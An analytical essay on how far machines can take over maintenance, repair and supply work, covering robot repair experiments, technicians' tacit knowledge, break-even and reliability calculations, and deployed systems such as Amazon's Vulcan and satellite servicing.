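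The real machine may differ from the drawings, so the software combines the drawings with camera images to estimate whether each part is where it should be. It multiplies the odds from the earlier information by the odds from the new image. If the drawing gives odds of 4 to 1 that a screw is in its place, and an image showing the screw gives odds of 3 to 1, the combined odds are 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. This method can correct for a part in the wrong position, but the robot can't tell whether a screw has seized just by seeing it in place.

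The complete system had a single arm with a gripper, a screwdriver, a depth camera and a force sensor. Friedrich and colleagues gave it four tasks, repeated each one five times, and counted a run as a success only if nobody had to help.

| Task | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a hole | 4 of 5 | 4.5 minutes |
| Remove and refit a panel held by two screws | 4 of 5 | 7.8 minutes |
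| Open a screwed cover to change the cooling lubricant | 5 of 5 | 8.4 minutes |
| Exchange a valve | 4 of 5 | 9.1 minutes |

For the valve, the robot had to undo two screws and an air hose, take the valve out, then reverse the sequence. The plan had 12 actions. The robot spent about six of the nine minutes moving between positions and less than two controlling the force of its contact with the parts.

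Noise in the force sensor spoiled one attempt with the peg, and the screwdriver twice had trouble picking up a screw from its storage position. The plan caused none of these three failures. Five runs are too few to establish how reliable the robot was, because four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. Even a small error rate per action adds up over a long job.

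The robot removed and fitted parts, and partly worked out for itself how to reach them. It did not diagnose faults, because the planner has to be given the part to remove. The planner also assumes that nothing else moves during the work, and it can remove parts only one at a time, not as an assembled group. One problem the researchers listed as unsolved was what the robot should do if wear or corrosion prevented it from taking something apart. Their experiments predate most work on robot foundation models, so they are weak evidence about what robots can do now. But they do show that exchanging a part is much easier to automate if somebody has already diagnosed the fault and every screw turns.

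### What Xerox's technicians knew

Much of what a mechanic knows isn't in any manual. The anthropologist Julian Orr spent fifteen years studying technicians who serviced photocopiers and other office machines for Xerox. He found that they had to understand the machine, its users and its surroundings together. According to Orr (2000), in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, the company saw their work as the rote repair of identical broken machines.

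One technician had a copier that had suddenly begun to make very faint copies. He found nothing wrong with it, ran out of ideas and changed the toner, which fixed the problem for no apparent reason. Then a user mentioned that he had refilled the toner bottle himself. The user had filled it with toner for another model, in which all the electrical charges are reversed. Inspecting the copier's mechanism would not have revealed that a person had caused the fault.

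Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells another of Orr's cases. After Xerox upgraded a circuit board, a short circuit in one component made the copier shut down and display an error code. The manual's instructions for that code covered only other components. A second code, which led to the right component, appeared only occasionally, if someone kept running the copier until it failed. Two technicians spent four hours finding this out. They then told their colleagues, who could recognise the fault much faster after hearing the story. Technicians learned about new faults mainly through such stories, often told over meals.

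Some of this knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. Some is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't easily put it into words. A mechanic may know how a nut feels just before its thread strips and still be unable to describe that feeling to an apprentice.

Xerox tried several times to put its technicians' knowledge into software. In 1993 it tested laptops with an expert system, a program that diagnoses faults from rules written by specialists. The system solved the problems its programmers had included, but most problems in the field were not among them. Orr knew of only one real fault that it had solved. According to Brand, technicians who saw a similar system in 1991 told its developers that it covered only common faults that everyone knew how to fix.

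A database called Eureka worked better because technicians wrote the entries themselves and experts checked them. In an early trial in France, Xerox compared 40 technicians who had access to Eureka with 40 similar ones who did not. After two months, parts costs and time per service were both about 10% lower in the group with access. This is good evidence that software can capture and spread some of what technicians know.

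But only about 20% of technicians ever wrote an entry. Orr suggests several reasons. A note in the margin of a manual makes sense beside the relevant diagram but loses that context in a database. Someone telling a story can add detail when a listener looks puzzled, whereas a writer has to guess what a stranger will need. And after ten years on the same machines, most technicians found their own methods too ordinary to report. These obstacles are more a matter of effort and habit than of principle. A language model might reduce them by turning a spoken account into a usable entry, though the entry would still lack whatever the technician could not put into words.

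Orr's findings also qualify the claim that repair jobs rarely repeat. He reports that most calls were routine and that the technicians diagnosed them almost automatically. A machine that handled only routine faults could therefore do a large share of the work on copiers, and perhaps on trucks. The company would still need skilled people for the other faults, and it could not always tell from the first report which calls would be difficult.

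### Moravec's paradox

A routine repair can be easy for a person but hard for a robot. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made humans so good at both that we hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people find it hard even when it isn't complicated. A related explanation is that engineers can't easily program a skill that nobody can describe. A mechanic can explain the rule for choosing a hose but not how their fingers find the start of a thread. Language models can also learn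 from vast amounts of text, but there is no comparable record of the forces a mechanic's hands apply.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is true. In his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers take little interest in either group and concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. A sample chosen that way will make the paradox look like a law.

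Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, since abstract reasoning may depend on the older abilities. The paradox has also failed as a forecast. Researchers gave computer vision as an example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. He warns that people who expect robotics to stay hard could be just as wrong.

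He thinks the more important distinction is between closed domains, where the rules are fixed and fully specified, and open ones. This seems to fit repair better than Moravec's contrast between reasoning and movement. A robot on an assembly line can fit a hose because engineers have made its task a closed domain. The same movement becomes hard on a muddy truck with a damaged thread. The expert system at Xerox didn't have to move anything, but it had a similar problem with diagnosis. It could handle the faults on its list but not the open-ended set that technicians met in the field.

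Moravec's paradox still fairly describes much of what computers and robots could do in 1988. It doesn't show how long repair will remain difficult for robots, because the time evolution took to produce a skill is a poor guide to how long engineers will need to reproduce it.

### Repair jobs in studies of AI exposure

Estimates of which occupations AI could affect most have rated repair jobs very differently. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They gave car mechanics 59% and bus and truck mechanics 73%, but supervisors of mechanics only 0.3%. The high figures for mechanics are surprising, because Frey and Osborne had treated manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces as obstacles to automation. The estimates were of what would become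 technically possible, not of how many people would lose their jobs. They rested on a few experts' judgements about a small set of occupations, and are now mainly of historical interest.

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Working with AI* (2025), analysed 200,000 conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot and scored occupations by how well AI handled the activities they involve. Tyre repairers and installers of car windows were among the 40 occupations with the lowest scores. The first report of Anthropic's Economic Index, also from 2025, matched conversations with the chatbot Claude to a US government list of occupational tasks. More than a third of the conversations concerned computing and mathematical work, and occupations with a lot of physical work hardly appeared.

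These low scores are not evidence about robots. Even if a robot could change any tyre perfectly, tyre repairers would still score low, because people don't use chatbots to change tyres. The scores may also understate what language models could do for mechanics. Diagnosing a fault, identifying a part and recording the repair are partly information work, and a mechanic could describe a symptom to a chatbot from beside the truck. An average for the whole occupation would hide the difference between those steps and undoing the nut.

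## Why not build a specialised machine for each support task?

The steps of a repair differ greatly in difficulty, and one machine doesn't have to do them all. One could change tyres, another replace hoses and a third look for leaks. With enough such machines, a mine might cover everything its mechanics do. Cost is the main obstacle, but the machines would also make mistakes, break down and leave some work to people.

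### The case for many narrow machines

Factories already divide work in this way. Adam Smith noted the advantages in pin-making in the eighteenth century, and Henry Ford's car plants took the idea much further. According to *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021), a Ford worker's cycle of operations took 514 minutes on average before the company divided its tasks finely. It had fallen to 2.3 minutes by about 1913, when the moving assembly line cut it to 1.2. Meanwhile, the labour needed per vehicle fell by 88%, and training that had once meant a long apprenticeship now took minutes. A factory organised like this can build cars even if none of its workers knows how to build a whole one.

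Drexler (2019) makes a similar argument about AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of narrower systems that together can do almost anything, whereas many writers had assumed that an AI system with very broad abilities would be a single agent. In a talk at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

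He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. Software can represent both tasks and services as lists of numbers and send each task to the nearest service. A task that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a service that trains new services. If that fails, it goes to broader and more expensive systems that do AI research. The collection is general, even if each service is narrow, because it can develop new services to fill its gaps.

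Drexler also gives reasons to expect specialisation. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little in common, so separate systems can learn them in parallel, and merging them would bring little benefit. Specialisation can even emerge without anyone planning it. In one translation system, a component sent each sentence fragment to a few of several thousand small networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of text during training. Single large language models have since handled a wider range of tasks than he seems to have expected, but that doesn't show that a collection of narrow systems couldn't do the same.

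The case for narrow machines is still strong in factories. Epoch AI judges that purpose-built automation will outperform a robot trained on a single task if the robot cannot transfer what it has learned. In Jacobs's *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Max Goncharov of the robotics company RemBrain argues that efficiency in factories means more specialised robots, and predicts that humanoids will do only "a tiny layer of tasks" there.

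But physical tiles cost more than software tiles. In Drexler's scheme, filling a gap takes data and computation, which he calls first-use costs. Once a translation service exists, copying it costs almost nothing, so millions of users can share those costs. Every mine that uses a hose-replacing machine needs its own, and something has to bring it to the truck. Matching the task to the right machine is also harder, because a mechanic often has to work for hours to find out which repair a truck needs, whereas the task is clear from a translation request.

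### Rare repairs and the break-even point

Suppose a company handles 10,000 repairs a year, of 1,000 different types. A few types are common and most are rare. The second most common type occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common type then comes up about 1,336 times a year and the rarest about once.

If a dedicated machine costs $100,000 to build and install, lasts ten years and saves $200 of labour per repair, it has to do 50 repairs a year to pay for itself, even without counting interest or its own upkeep. Only 26 types of repair come up more often than that, and together they account for about 51% of all repairs. The other 974 types average about five repairs a year each. The company could therefore automate about half of its repairs with 26 kinds of machine, but would need 974 more kinds to automate the rest.

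These numbers are invented, and real repairs may be more or less concentrated in a few types. If all 1,000 types were equally common, each would come up ten times a year and none would justify a machine. In the hypothetical mine with 50 trucks, even the common faults each come up only 30 times a year, too rarely to justify any machine with this break-even point.

Combemale and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about production in a formal model that treats people as generalists and machines as specialists. The machines handle fast work better but cost more to move from one step to another. At high volumes, a firm automates all but the longest steps, and at middle volumes it automates steps of middle length. At low volumes, it automates nothing because its machines would stand idle too much, and a rare repair resembles production at a very low volume. The researchers found a comparable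 pattern of automation in a US government study from 1898 that covered about 15,700 steps in making 671 products.

Their model also includes the cost of splitting up work. Each handover takes time and can introduce errors. In the semiconductor factories they studied, loading and unloading machines made up more than 10% of the production cost of many steps. A mine that sent one machine to remove a guard and another to undo the hose behind it would have similar costs, because each machine would need to drive up, find the part and get into position.

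In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a study of the American telephone company AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report that connecting calls by machine was cost-effective only in larger markets, and that it spread as the technology improved or the service areas grew. A company that repaired trucks for many mines could also benefit from higher volume. With ten times as many repairs, 267 types of repair would pass the threshold of 50 a year and cover about 82% of the jobs. But the mines would have to share the machines, which is easier if the mines are close together.

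### What the installation costs

The robot itself accounts for only part of the $100,000. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, puts its share at about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots. Jacobs, who quotes him, attributes the other $80 to safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. In McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, Kelkar says large transformation projects spend five dollars on designing safety systems and infrastructure for every dollar on the robot, which would make the robot's share about $17 in $100. Both figures come from Kelkar, so the second doesn't confirm the first. They also describe robot installations in general, and the split for repair machines could be quite different.

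If the robot in the example accounts for 20% of the total cost, it costs $20,000 and everything else costs $80,000. Getting the robot for free would lower the break-even point from 50 repairs a year to only 40. Halving the other costs would lower it to 30.

Etienne Lacroix, whose company Vention sells automation equipment online, describes some of those other costs in McKinsey's *The robotics revolution*. An engineer who installs a robot has to learn one program for the robot, another for the controller that coordinates the machinery and a third for designing the robot's work area. Nobody can be sure the result works until it is built and tested, and if it doesn't, fixing it takes more time. In a McKinsey survey, 61% of executives named a lack of in-house capability as one of the main barriers, even where they had found a good business case.

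These costs are probably falling. Kelkar says that AI and easier programming are already changing the ratio. Engineers can test an installation in a digital twin (a detailed simulation) before they buy anything, and lighter robots may need less protective equipment. Ujjwal Kumar of Teradyne Robotics told McKinsey that Universal Robots, one of its companies, had installed 100,000 arms in only six configurations. Customers adapt the same arm to different jobs by changing its software and the tool at its end. Lacroix reported that Vention's projects from 2024 paid for themselves in 1.3 years on average, compared with 1.7–2 years four years earlier. Kumar and Lacroix both have products to sell, and Vention's average covers only the projects that customers chose to go ahead with, which are presumably the tasks with the most volume.

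The table shows what a lower break-even point would do for the company with 10,000 repairs.

| Repairs a year needed to justify automation | Types worth automating | Share of all repairs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 26 | 51% |
| More than 25 | 53 | 61% |
| More than 10 | 133 | 73% |
| More than 5 | 267 | 82% |
| More than 2 | 667 | 95% |

Each time the break-even point halves, the number of types worth automating doubles, but the share of repairs they cover rises by only about nine percentage points. A few halvings would still cover most of the work. In the last row, the company would probably own some standard arms rather than 667 different machines, and would reprogram them for hundreds of different jobs, each of which might come up only three times a year. If reprogramming were that cheap, the arms would be close to general-purpose robots. Cheaper reprogramming therefore weakens the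 cost argument against automation partly by making the machines less specialised.

The company could also reduce the number of types of repair. A module swap replaces a whole unit, such as a pump with its seals, motor and sensor, so a machine can do the same job whichever part inside has failed. Suppose a redesign of the trucks turned all 1,000 types of repair into swaps of 40 modules, distributed as unevenly as before. The rarest swap would be needed 58 times a year, so all 40 would pass the original threshold of 50. Operators have already redesigned some sites to suit robots in this way.

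Replacing whole modules is probably the best answer to the problem of rare repairs, but it has drawbacks. The company throws away a good motor along with a worn seal, unless someone repairs the old module elsewhere. The connectors between modules can corrode or bend, and a collision may damage the frame that holds the modules. Modular design also does little for the trucks a mine already owns.

### Ten steps in a row

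Even if the company could afford all the machines, they would have to work well together. Suppose a repair takes ten steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole repair succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole repair succeeds about 90% of the time.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model on this kind of multiplication. He named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. A worker's skill at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives the task on average. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. A firm with n tasks then has an expected output of:

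E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the firm's capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. Because the q values multiply, one very bad step can ruin the output even if the other nine are done well. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

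A machine that notices its own mistakes can partly escape this assumption by trying again. If it succeeds at a step with probability q, notices a share d of its failures and retries once after each of those, the step succeeds with probability:

q + (1 − q) × d × q

With q = 0.95 and d = 0.9, this comes to about 99.3%. The ten-step repair now succeeds about 93% of the time, slightly more often than with 99% reliable steps and no retries.

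About seven repairs in 100 would still fail. In about five of those, the machine would not detect the error, so a truck might go back to work with a loose fitting. In the other two or so, the machine would detect that both attempts had failed and could call a person. Better detection would therefore help more than a third attempt.

The formula also assumes that the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. This is reasonable if a screwdriver fails to pick up a screw, as happened twice to the robot that Friedrich and colleagues built, but too optimistic if a nut has seized. The same pull will probably fail again, and a harder pull may strip the thread and make the fault worse.

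The order of the checks also matters. In a version of Kremer's model with successive stages, workers can detect a mistake before anyone wastes more work on the product. In his example, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the result was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end, where a mistake destroys the most value. A repair crew could test a new hose before refitting the guards in front of it, so that they would lose only a few minutes to a leak instead of an hour.

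Module swaps also help by reducing the number of steps. If a swap takes only three steps, it succeeds without retries 86% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, and 97% of the time when each step is 99% reliable. Guides that push a part into line and screws that stay attached to their cover would also make each step more likely to succeed, even with the same robot.

### Who repairs the repair machines?

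Companies that buy robots take on more repair work. Kelkar (2025) advises them to consider early whether they have workers who can repair and maintain the robots. If machines do the repairs instead, those machines will need repairs too, which seems to start an endless chain.

The total work in the chain is small, however. Suppose each machine needs 0.1 hours of repair per operating hour, and repair machines break down as often as the machines they serve. Then 100 machines need 10 repair machines. Those 10 need one more, which needs a tenth of another's time, for a total of 10 + 1 + 0.1 + …, or about 11.1. In general, N machines that each need r hours of repair per operating hour require N × r / (1 − r) repair machines. Even at r = 0.5, 100 machines would need only 100 repair machines. The sum grows without limit only if each machine needs at least an hour of repair per operating hour.

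The sum treats the repair machines as interchangeable, but specialised ones are not. If only one kind of machine can replace a gearbox, the mine needs at least one of that kind, even if it works only an hour a month. Having 11 repair machines also doesn't help if one of them has a fault that none of the others can mend.

Repair machines could maintain one another, as doctors treat other doctors, which would avoid an endless chain of machines each built to repair the last. A machine that replaces hoses could service one that replaces motors, and vice versa. This works without people only if every fault in every machine, including the repair machines, can be fixed by another machine in the group.

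Adding more kinds of machine may make this harder. If each new kind has 20 possible faults that no existing machine can mend, building one to handle a single repair task creates 20 more. The company would keep adding machines and never finish. Standard parts could prevent this. If the trucks and the repair machines are all built from the same 40 modules, a machine that can swap those modules on a truck can probably swap them on another repair machine, and a new kind of machine adds few faults that existing machines can't mend.

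If trucks and repair machines share standard modules, a design flaw in one module could disable both at the same time. A mine could reduce this risk by keeping some mechanics, or some repair machines with a different design. It would still need new modules from factories, which have machines of their own to maintain.

### The work that is left to people

Automation usually leaves some tasks to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this affects them, mainly in process industries, where operators monitor automatic control systems. A designer who considers operators unreliable tries to automate their work, but still leaves them the tasks the designer can't think how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them.

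The tasks left to people can also become harder. An operator who rarely controls the plant by hand loses fine timing skills, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build up. Watching closely cannot make up for this, because even a motivated person cannot keep looking for rare events on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

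Much of this applies to people who supervise robots today. The trade publication The Robot Report recommends having people supervise at a high level and step in when something unexpected happens, because teleoperation takes up almost all of an operator's attention. This would reduce the number of people needed per robot, but would put them in the position Bainbridge described.

Her argument seems to apply less well to mechanics, because they would still work with their hands. Suppose ten mechanics share the 10,000 repairs in the example above. On average, each sees a given rare type about once every two years. If machines take over the 26 common types and the company keeps five mechanics, each would see a given rare type about once a year. They would get more practice at difficult repairs, but their work would be more demanding. Apprentices would lose the common repairs, which were the ones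 they could learn on.

Bainbridge also suggests remedies, such as having operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies. All of this costs money, and she notes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because people rarely have to intervene. A mine could likewise let apprentices do some of the common repairs, even though a machine would do them more cheaply.

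In the O-ring model, the remaining human work may also become more valuable. Suppose machines do nine steps of a repair and a person does the tenth. If each machine succeeds 90% of the time, raising the person's success rate from 90% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole repair by about 1.9 percentage points. If each machine succeeds 99% of the time, the same improvement adds about 4.6 points. As the machines improve, a company gains more from having a skilled person do the last step, but it would also gain more from a better machine for that step, so the incentive to automate it grows too.

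*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better, so the worker's income can rise. The return to automating a task also depends on which other tasks a firm has already automated, so a firm may do best to automate several at once or none. This result is theoretical, but a hose repair gives a simple example. If a machine can remove the old hose but not fit the new one, a mechanic still has to travel to the truck, and the company saves only a few minutes. If a machine can do both, the company saves the journey as well. A company could therefore gain little from each repair machine it buys until it has the one that makes the visit unnecessary.

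Some of the remaining repairs may not be worth doing. Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, rather than rely on an operator to rescue it. The equivalent in repair is to retire a machine with a rare fault and use a spare. This makes sense for a small warehouse robot if a new one costs less than hours of diagnosis, but much less sense for a truck that carries 300 tonnes.

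## Which maintenance and supply tasks have machines already taken over?

Machines already inspect industrial sites, exchange parts in equipment designed for automated replacement, and move goods around warehouses. People usually take over when something unexpected happens. Where nobody can reach a machine, as on Mars, engineers try to make it last without repair, which removes some of the maintenance work instead of automating it.

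### Inspection

Machines have taken over inspection more fully than any other part of maintenance. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, walks a set route around a site, reads gauges and takes thermal images. Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* reports that several thousand of these robots patrol oil platforms, nuclear sites and factories. It also reports that when conditions got worse, Spot stopped, recorded the obstruction and alerted a person. The author, who runs a software company, gives no failure rates, so the article doesn't show how often people have to step in.

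The site needs little redesign. An employee leads Spot along the route once and marks what it should check. According to Epoch AI, four-legged robots run for at most two hours on a battery, but Spot can walk back to a dock and recharge, so it does a small part of its own logistics. It does not repair the leaks it finds, and it depends on technicians for its own repairs.

Much of the work that inspection robots save is in getting people to the equipment. ASME describes a General Electric robot that climbs the inside walls of a boiler on magnetic rollers, checks the tubes and blasts away deposits with water jets. Without it, workers would have to dismantle the boiler and put up scaffolding. Suppose the scaffolding takes 40 hours and one inspection in ten finds a fault that only a person can repair. Ten inspections by hand need 400 hours of scaffolding. With the robot, workers put up scaffolding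 only once, for the repair, and save 360 hours. Setting up the robot uses some of the time saved, and the robot also needs a pilot.

Underwater robots save even more on the cost of reaching equipment. Around 2019, a ship with divers or remotely operated vehicles cost oil companies between $80,000 and $350,000 a day. Eelume, a snake-like Norwegian robot, was meant to stay in a dock on the seabed instead. It could inspect equipment alone after a person had guided it through the routine several times, but an operator had to choose its tools and direct it for maintenance and repair, such as clearing debris or turning a valve. Hydrus, a cheaper robot at about $45,000, films pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres but cannot touch them.

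The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec uses LineScout, a robot that rolls along live power lines and crosses the obstacles on them. An operator can also use it to tighten a loose bolt or clamp a broken strand. Another operator-controlled robot, CISBOT, crawls through cast-iron gas mains and injects sealant into the joints while the gas is still flowing. In both cases, engineers knew beforehand what kind of fault the robot would find. A city's gas network has thousands of similar joints, so sealing them is more like production than like most repairs to a haul truck.

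### Repairs on equipment built for them

Radiation has forced nuclear engineers to work at a distance since the 1940s. In their early systems, mechanical arms copied the movements of an operator behind thick glass. At JET, a fusion experiment near Oxford that closed in 2023, operators sent a pair of arms into the reactor vessel on a long boom to replace tiles on its inner wall, and felt the contact forces through their controls. This work is mostly teleoperation, in which a person provides the perception and judgement and the arms provide reach and protection. The equipment must also be designed for the arms, with guide pins, lifting points and bolts that cannot fall out.

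Technicians can repair such arms once they have brought them out and decontaminated them, but they can't always bring a robot out. Quince, which entered a damaged reactor building at Fukushima in 2011, lost contact when its communication cable failed, and its operators had to leave it inside.

Machines can already swap an electric car's battery without an operator. At stations run by the Chinese car maker Nio, a machine under the car unfastens the battery, lowers it and fits a charged one in about five minutes. Nio could automate this because it designed the car, the battery and the station to fit together. Better Place, an Israeli company that built similar stations earlier, could persuade only one car maker, Renault, to produce a compatible car, and went bankrupt in 2013. Technicians still maintain the stations, and a car with a bent battery mount has to go to a workshop.

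Data centres have used robots for decades in their tape libraries, which store data on cartridges. A robot finds a cartridge by its barcode, carries it to a drive and later puts it back. The cartridges are all the same shape, and the robot handles almost nothing else. Large libraries can have two robots, so that if one fails, the other can keep working until a technician repairs the fault.

Ordinary servers are more difficult for a robot because cables hang in front of them and their connectors vary. Researchers at Microsoft have built prototypes that clean and reseat network connections. For disks, operators use software that keeps copies of the data on several disks, so they can leave a dead one in place until enough have failed to justify a technician's visit. This can save more labour than a robot that changes disks.

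In February 2020, Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicle, MEV-1, docked with Intelsat 901, a communications satellite that was running out of fuel. MEV-1 pushed a probe into the nozzle of the satellite's main engine, pulled itself tight against the satellite, and used its own thrusters to steer both craft for about five years, without refuelling or repairing the satellite. Intelsat 901 was not designed for servicing, so Northrop Grumman designed MEV-1 around an engine nozzle and a mounting ring that most large satellites in geostationary orbit have. Designing repair machines around a feature that thousands of older machines share may be the best hope for equipment like the mine's existing trucks. Nobody can repair MEV-1, though, so if its thrusters fail, the satellite it is holding loses the use of them too.

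### Vulcan's hands and the hands around it

Warehouse robots show how well specialised machines can handle varied objects, and better figures are available for them than for repair robots. Only a few thousand of Amazon's million or more robots are arms that handle goods or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Most of the others move things from place to place.

One of the arms, Vulcan, puts items on crowded fabric shelves, a job that Amazon's workers do more than 14 billion times a year. A person pulls an elastic band aside with one hand, pushes the other items together and slides the new one in. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot divides these movements between separate devices. A foam disc turns the item the right way round, and a hook opens the band. An arm then pushes the other items aside with an aluminium plank, and small conveyor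 belts in its gripper feed the new item into the gap. The researchers chose specialised devices over fewer, more general ones because the specialised devices could work in parallel and each was more reliable. The system works in practice, and it divides labour in the same way as a team of narrow repair machines would.

Observers checked 100,000 attempts by Vulcan robots to stow items. About 86% succeeded, and 9% failed but left the item in the gripper for another try. Nearly 5% caused a defect, usually an item falling on the floor. Vulcan succeeded 91% of the time when it could use free space, but only 67% of the time when it had to sweep other items aside first. Even so, the robots stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

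Vulcan still needs people to prepare items and deal with its errors. One worker unpacks the items, checks them for damage, removes anything unsuitable (such as liquids) and feeds three robots. Each robot stows 224 items an hour, so the three stow 672. If the error rates from the 100,000 attempts apply, they also drop or damage about 31 items an hour in total. If each of these takes a person a minute to deal with, the three robots need about one and a half people, including the worker who feeds them. That is roughly 440 items per hour of human work, or 1.8 times what a person stows by hand. The estimate leaves out the technicians who maintain the robots and the mistakes that human stowers make.

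Picking items out of the shelves went less well. In a trial from January to March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 90.9% of the 5,157 extractions it tried. But BTW Media points out that it had received 6,561 requests, so it completed only 71.5% of them. In about 19% of cases, the software could not find a workable plan and passed the request to a person. Huxiu notes that this can also mean an extra trip for the whole shelf.

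These figures are well below the reliability of over 99% that roboticists gave Epoch AI for robots in such warehouses. The roboticists may have had simpler robots in mind, or may not have counted requests for help as failures. Either way, their figure seems a poor basis for estimating how much help a robot like Vulcan needs.

The trial is well over a year old, and Vulcan has probably improved since. Amazon claimed in 2025 that Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses, and uses it mainly for the highest and lowest shelves, which people need a ladder or have to crouch to reach. Vulcan works in Spokane and Hamburg, and Amazon does not plan wider use until 2027, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Amazon announced another system, Blue Jay, which coordinates several arms, in October 2025, but no longer used it in its operations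 by the following February, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

People also repair the robots. *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026) reports that, according to Amazon, its most automated sites typically need 30% more staff for reliability, maintenance and engineering. These sites could still need fewer workers per parcel overall.

### Loading and unloading

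Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than a person, once an employee has moved it into position. Boxes suit the robot because suction cups can grip their flat sides. Epoch AI puts the robot's price at $300,000 to $500,000.

Machines have been slower to take over truck loading. At the Amazon warehouse that Fortune (2024) visited, robots carried orders to the exit docks, where workers moved them onto a truck. Some of Amazon's newer robotic arms pack parcels into wheeled carts, but a person or another machine still has to load the carts into the truck and secure them.

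Autonomous resupply vehicles also often depend on people to load them. Aethon's T3 robots carry supplies between hospital floors, but staff load them. Between 2011 and 2014, US Marines in Afghanistan used K-MAX, an uncrewed helicopter that could fly to a base and release the cargo hanging beneath it. People on the ground packed the cargo, attached it to the hook, and refuelled and maintained the helicopter. Loading changes with every cargo, whereas driving or flying is one task for the whole trip. A standard container reduces that variation, as a standard battery does for Nio.

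### Lasting without repair

If nobody can reach a machine, its designers can give it spare parts that are already installed. How much this helps depends on how long the machine has to last. For a part that does not age, so that it is equally likely to fail in any month, the probability of surviving for a time t is:

R = e^(−t/m)

Here m is the part's mean life. A part with a mean life of ten years has a 61% chance of surviving five years. If the machine has three such parts, needs only one, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives five years is 1 − (1 − 0.61)³, or about 94%.

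Suppose a whole machine has 20 essential functions, such as steering, cooling and power, and stops if it loses any of them. The table shows its chance of still working if each function depends on one, two or three of these parts.

| Time without repair | One part for each function | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 61% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| One year | 14% | 83% | 98% |
| Five years | Under 0.01% | 3% | 28% |

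With two of every part, the machine will very probably last three months but will almost certainly fail within five years. With six of every part, it has a 93% chance of lasting five years. If a mechanic replaces every failed part within a week, two of each are enough for a chance of about 96%, because the machine stops only if the second part fails during that same week. A little duplicate equipment can therefore replace a mechanic for a season, but over several years a mechanic greatly reduces the number of duplicates needed.

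The calculation optimistically assumes that copies fail independently. Salt water, a software error or a bad batch of seals can disable all of them at once. If one failure in ten disables every copy, the chance that a function with three parts survives five years falls from 94% to about 91%, and no number of extra copies can raise it above 95%. For the machine with 20 functions, the maximum is then 37%. Using copies of a different design helps, and so does using fewer parts. Amazon halved the number of parts when it developed Hercules, a robot that carries shelves, which Huxiu reports made the robot easier to build and maintain. If all the parts fail equally often and the robot needs every one of them, halving their number halves the number of breakdowns.

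A sealed environment reduces failures too. In 2018, Microsoft put a container with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, filled it with dry nitrogen and left it there for two years. The company reported that the servers failed about one-eighth as often as similar ones on land. It suspected that the nitrogen helped, as did having no people around to bump into things. Microsoft has since ended the project, but the result suggests that ordinary data centres need some repairs only because air and people can get in.

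Redundancy avoids most of the diagnosis and all of the dismantling that a repair robot would have to do. If a pump stops, the machine switches to another, and nobody has to find out whether the first one had a worn bearing or a broken wire. But the designers have to decide in advance what to duplicate, and a second pump doesn't help if a fishing net is wrapped around the propeller.

### Repair from another planet

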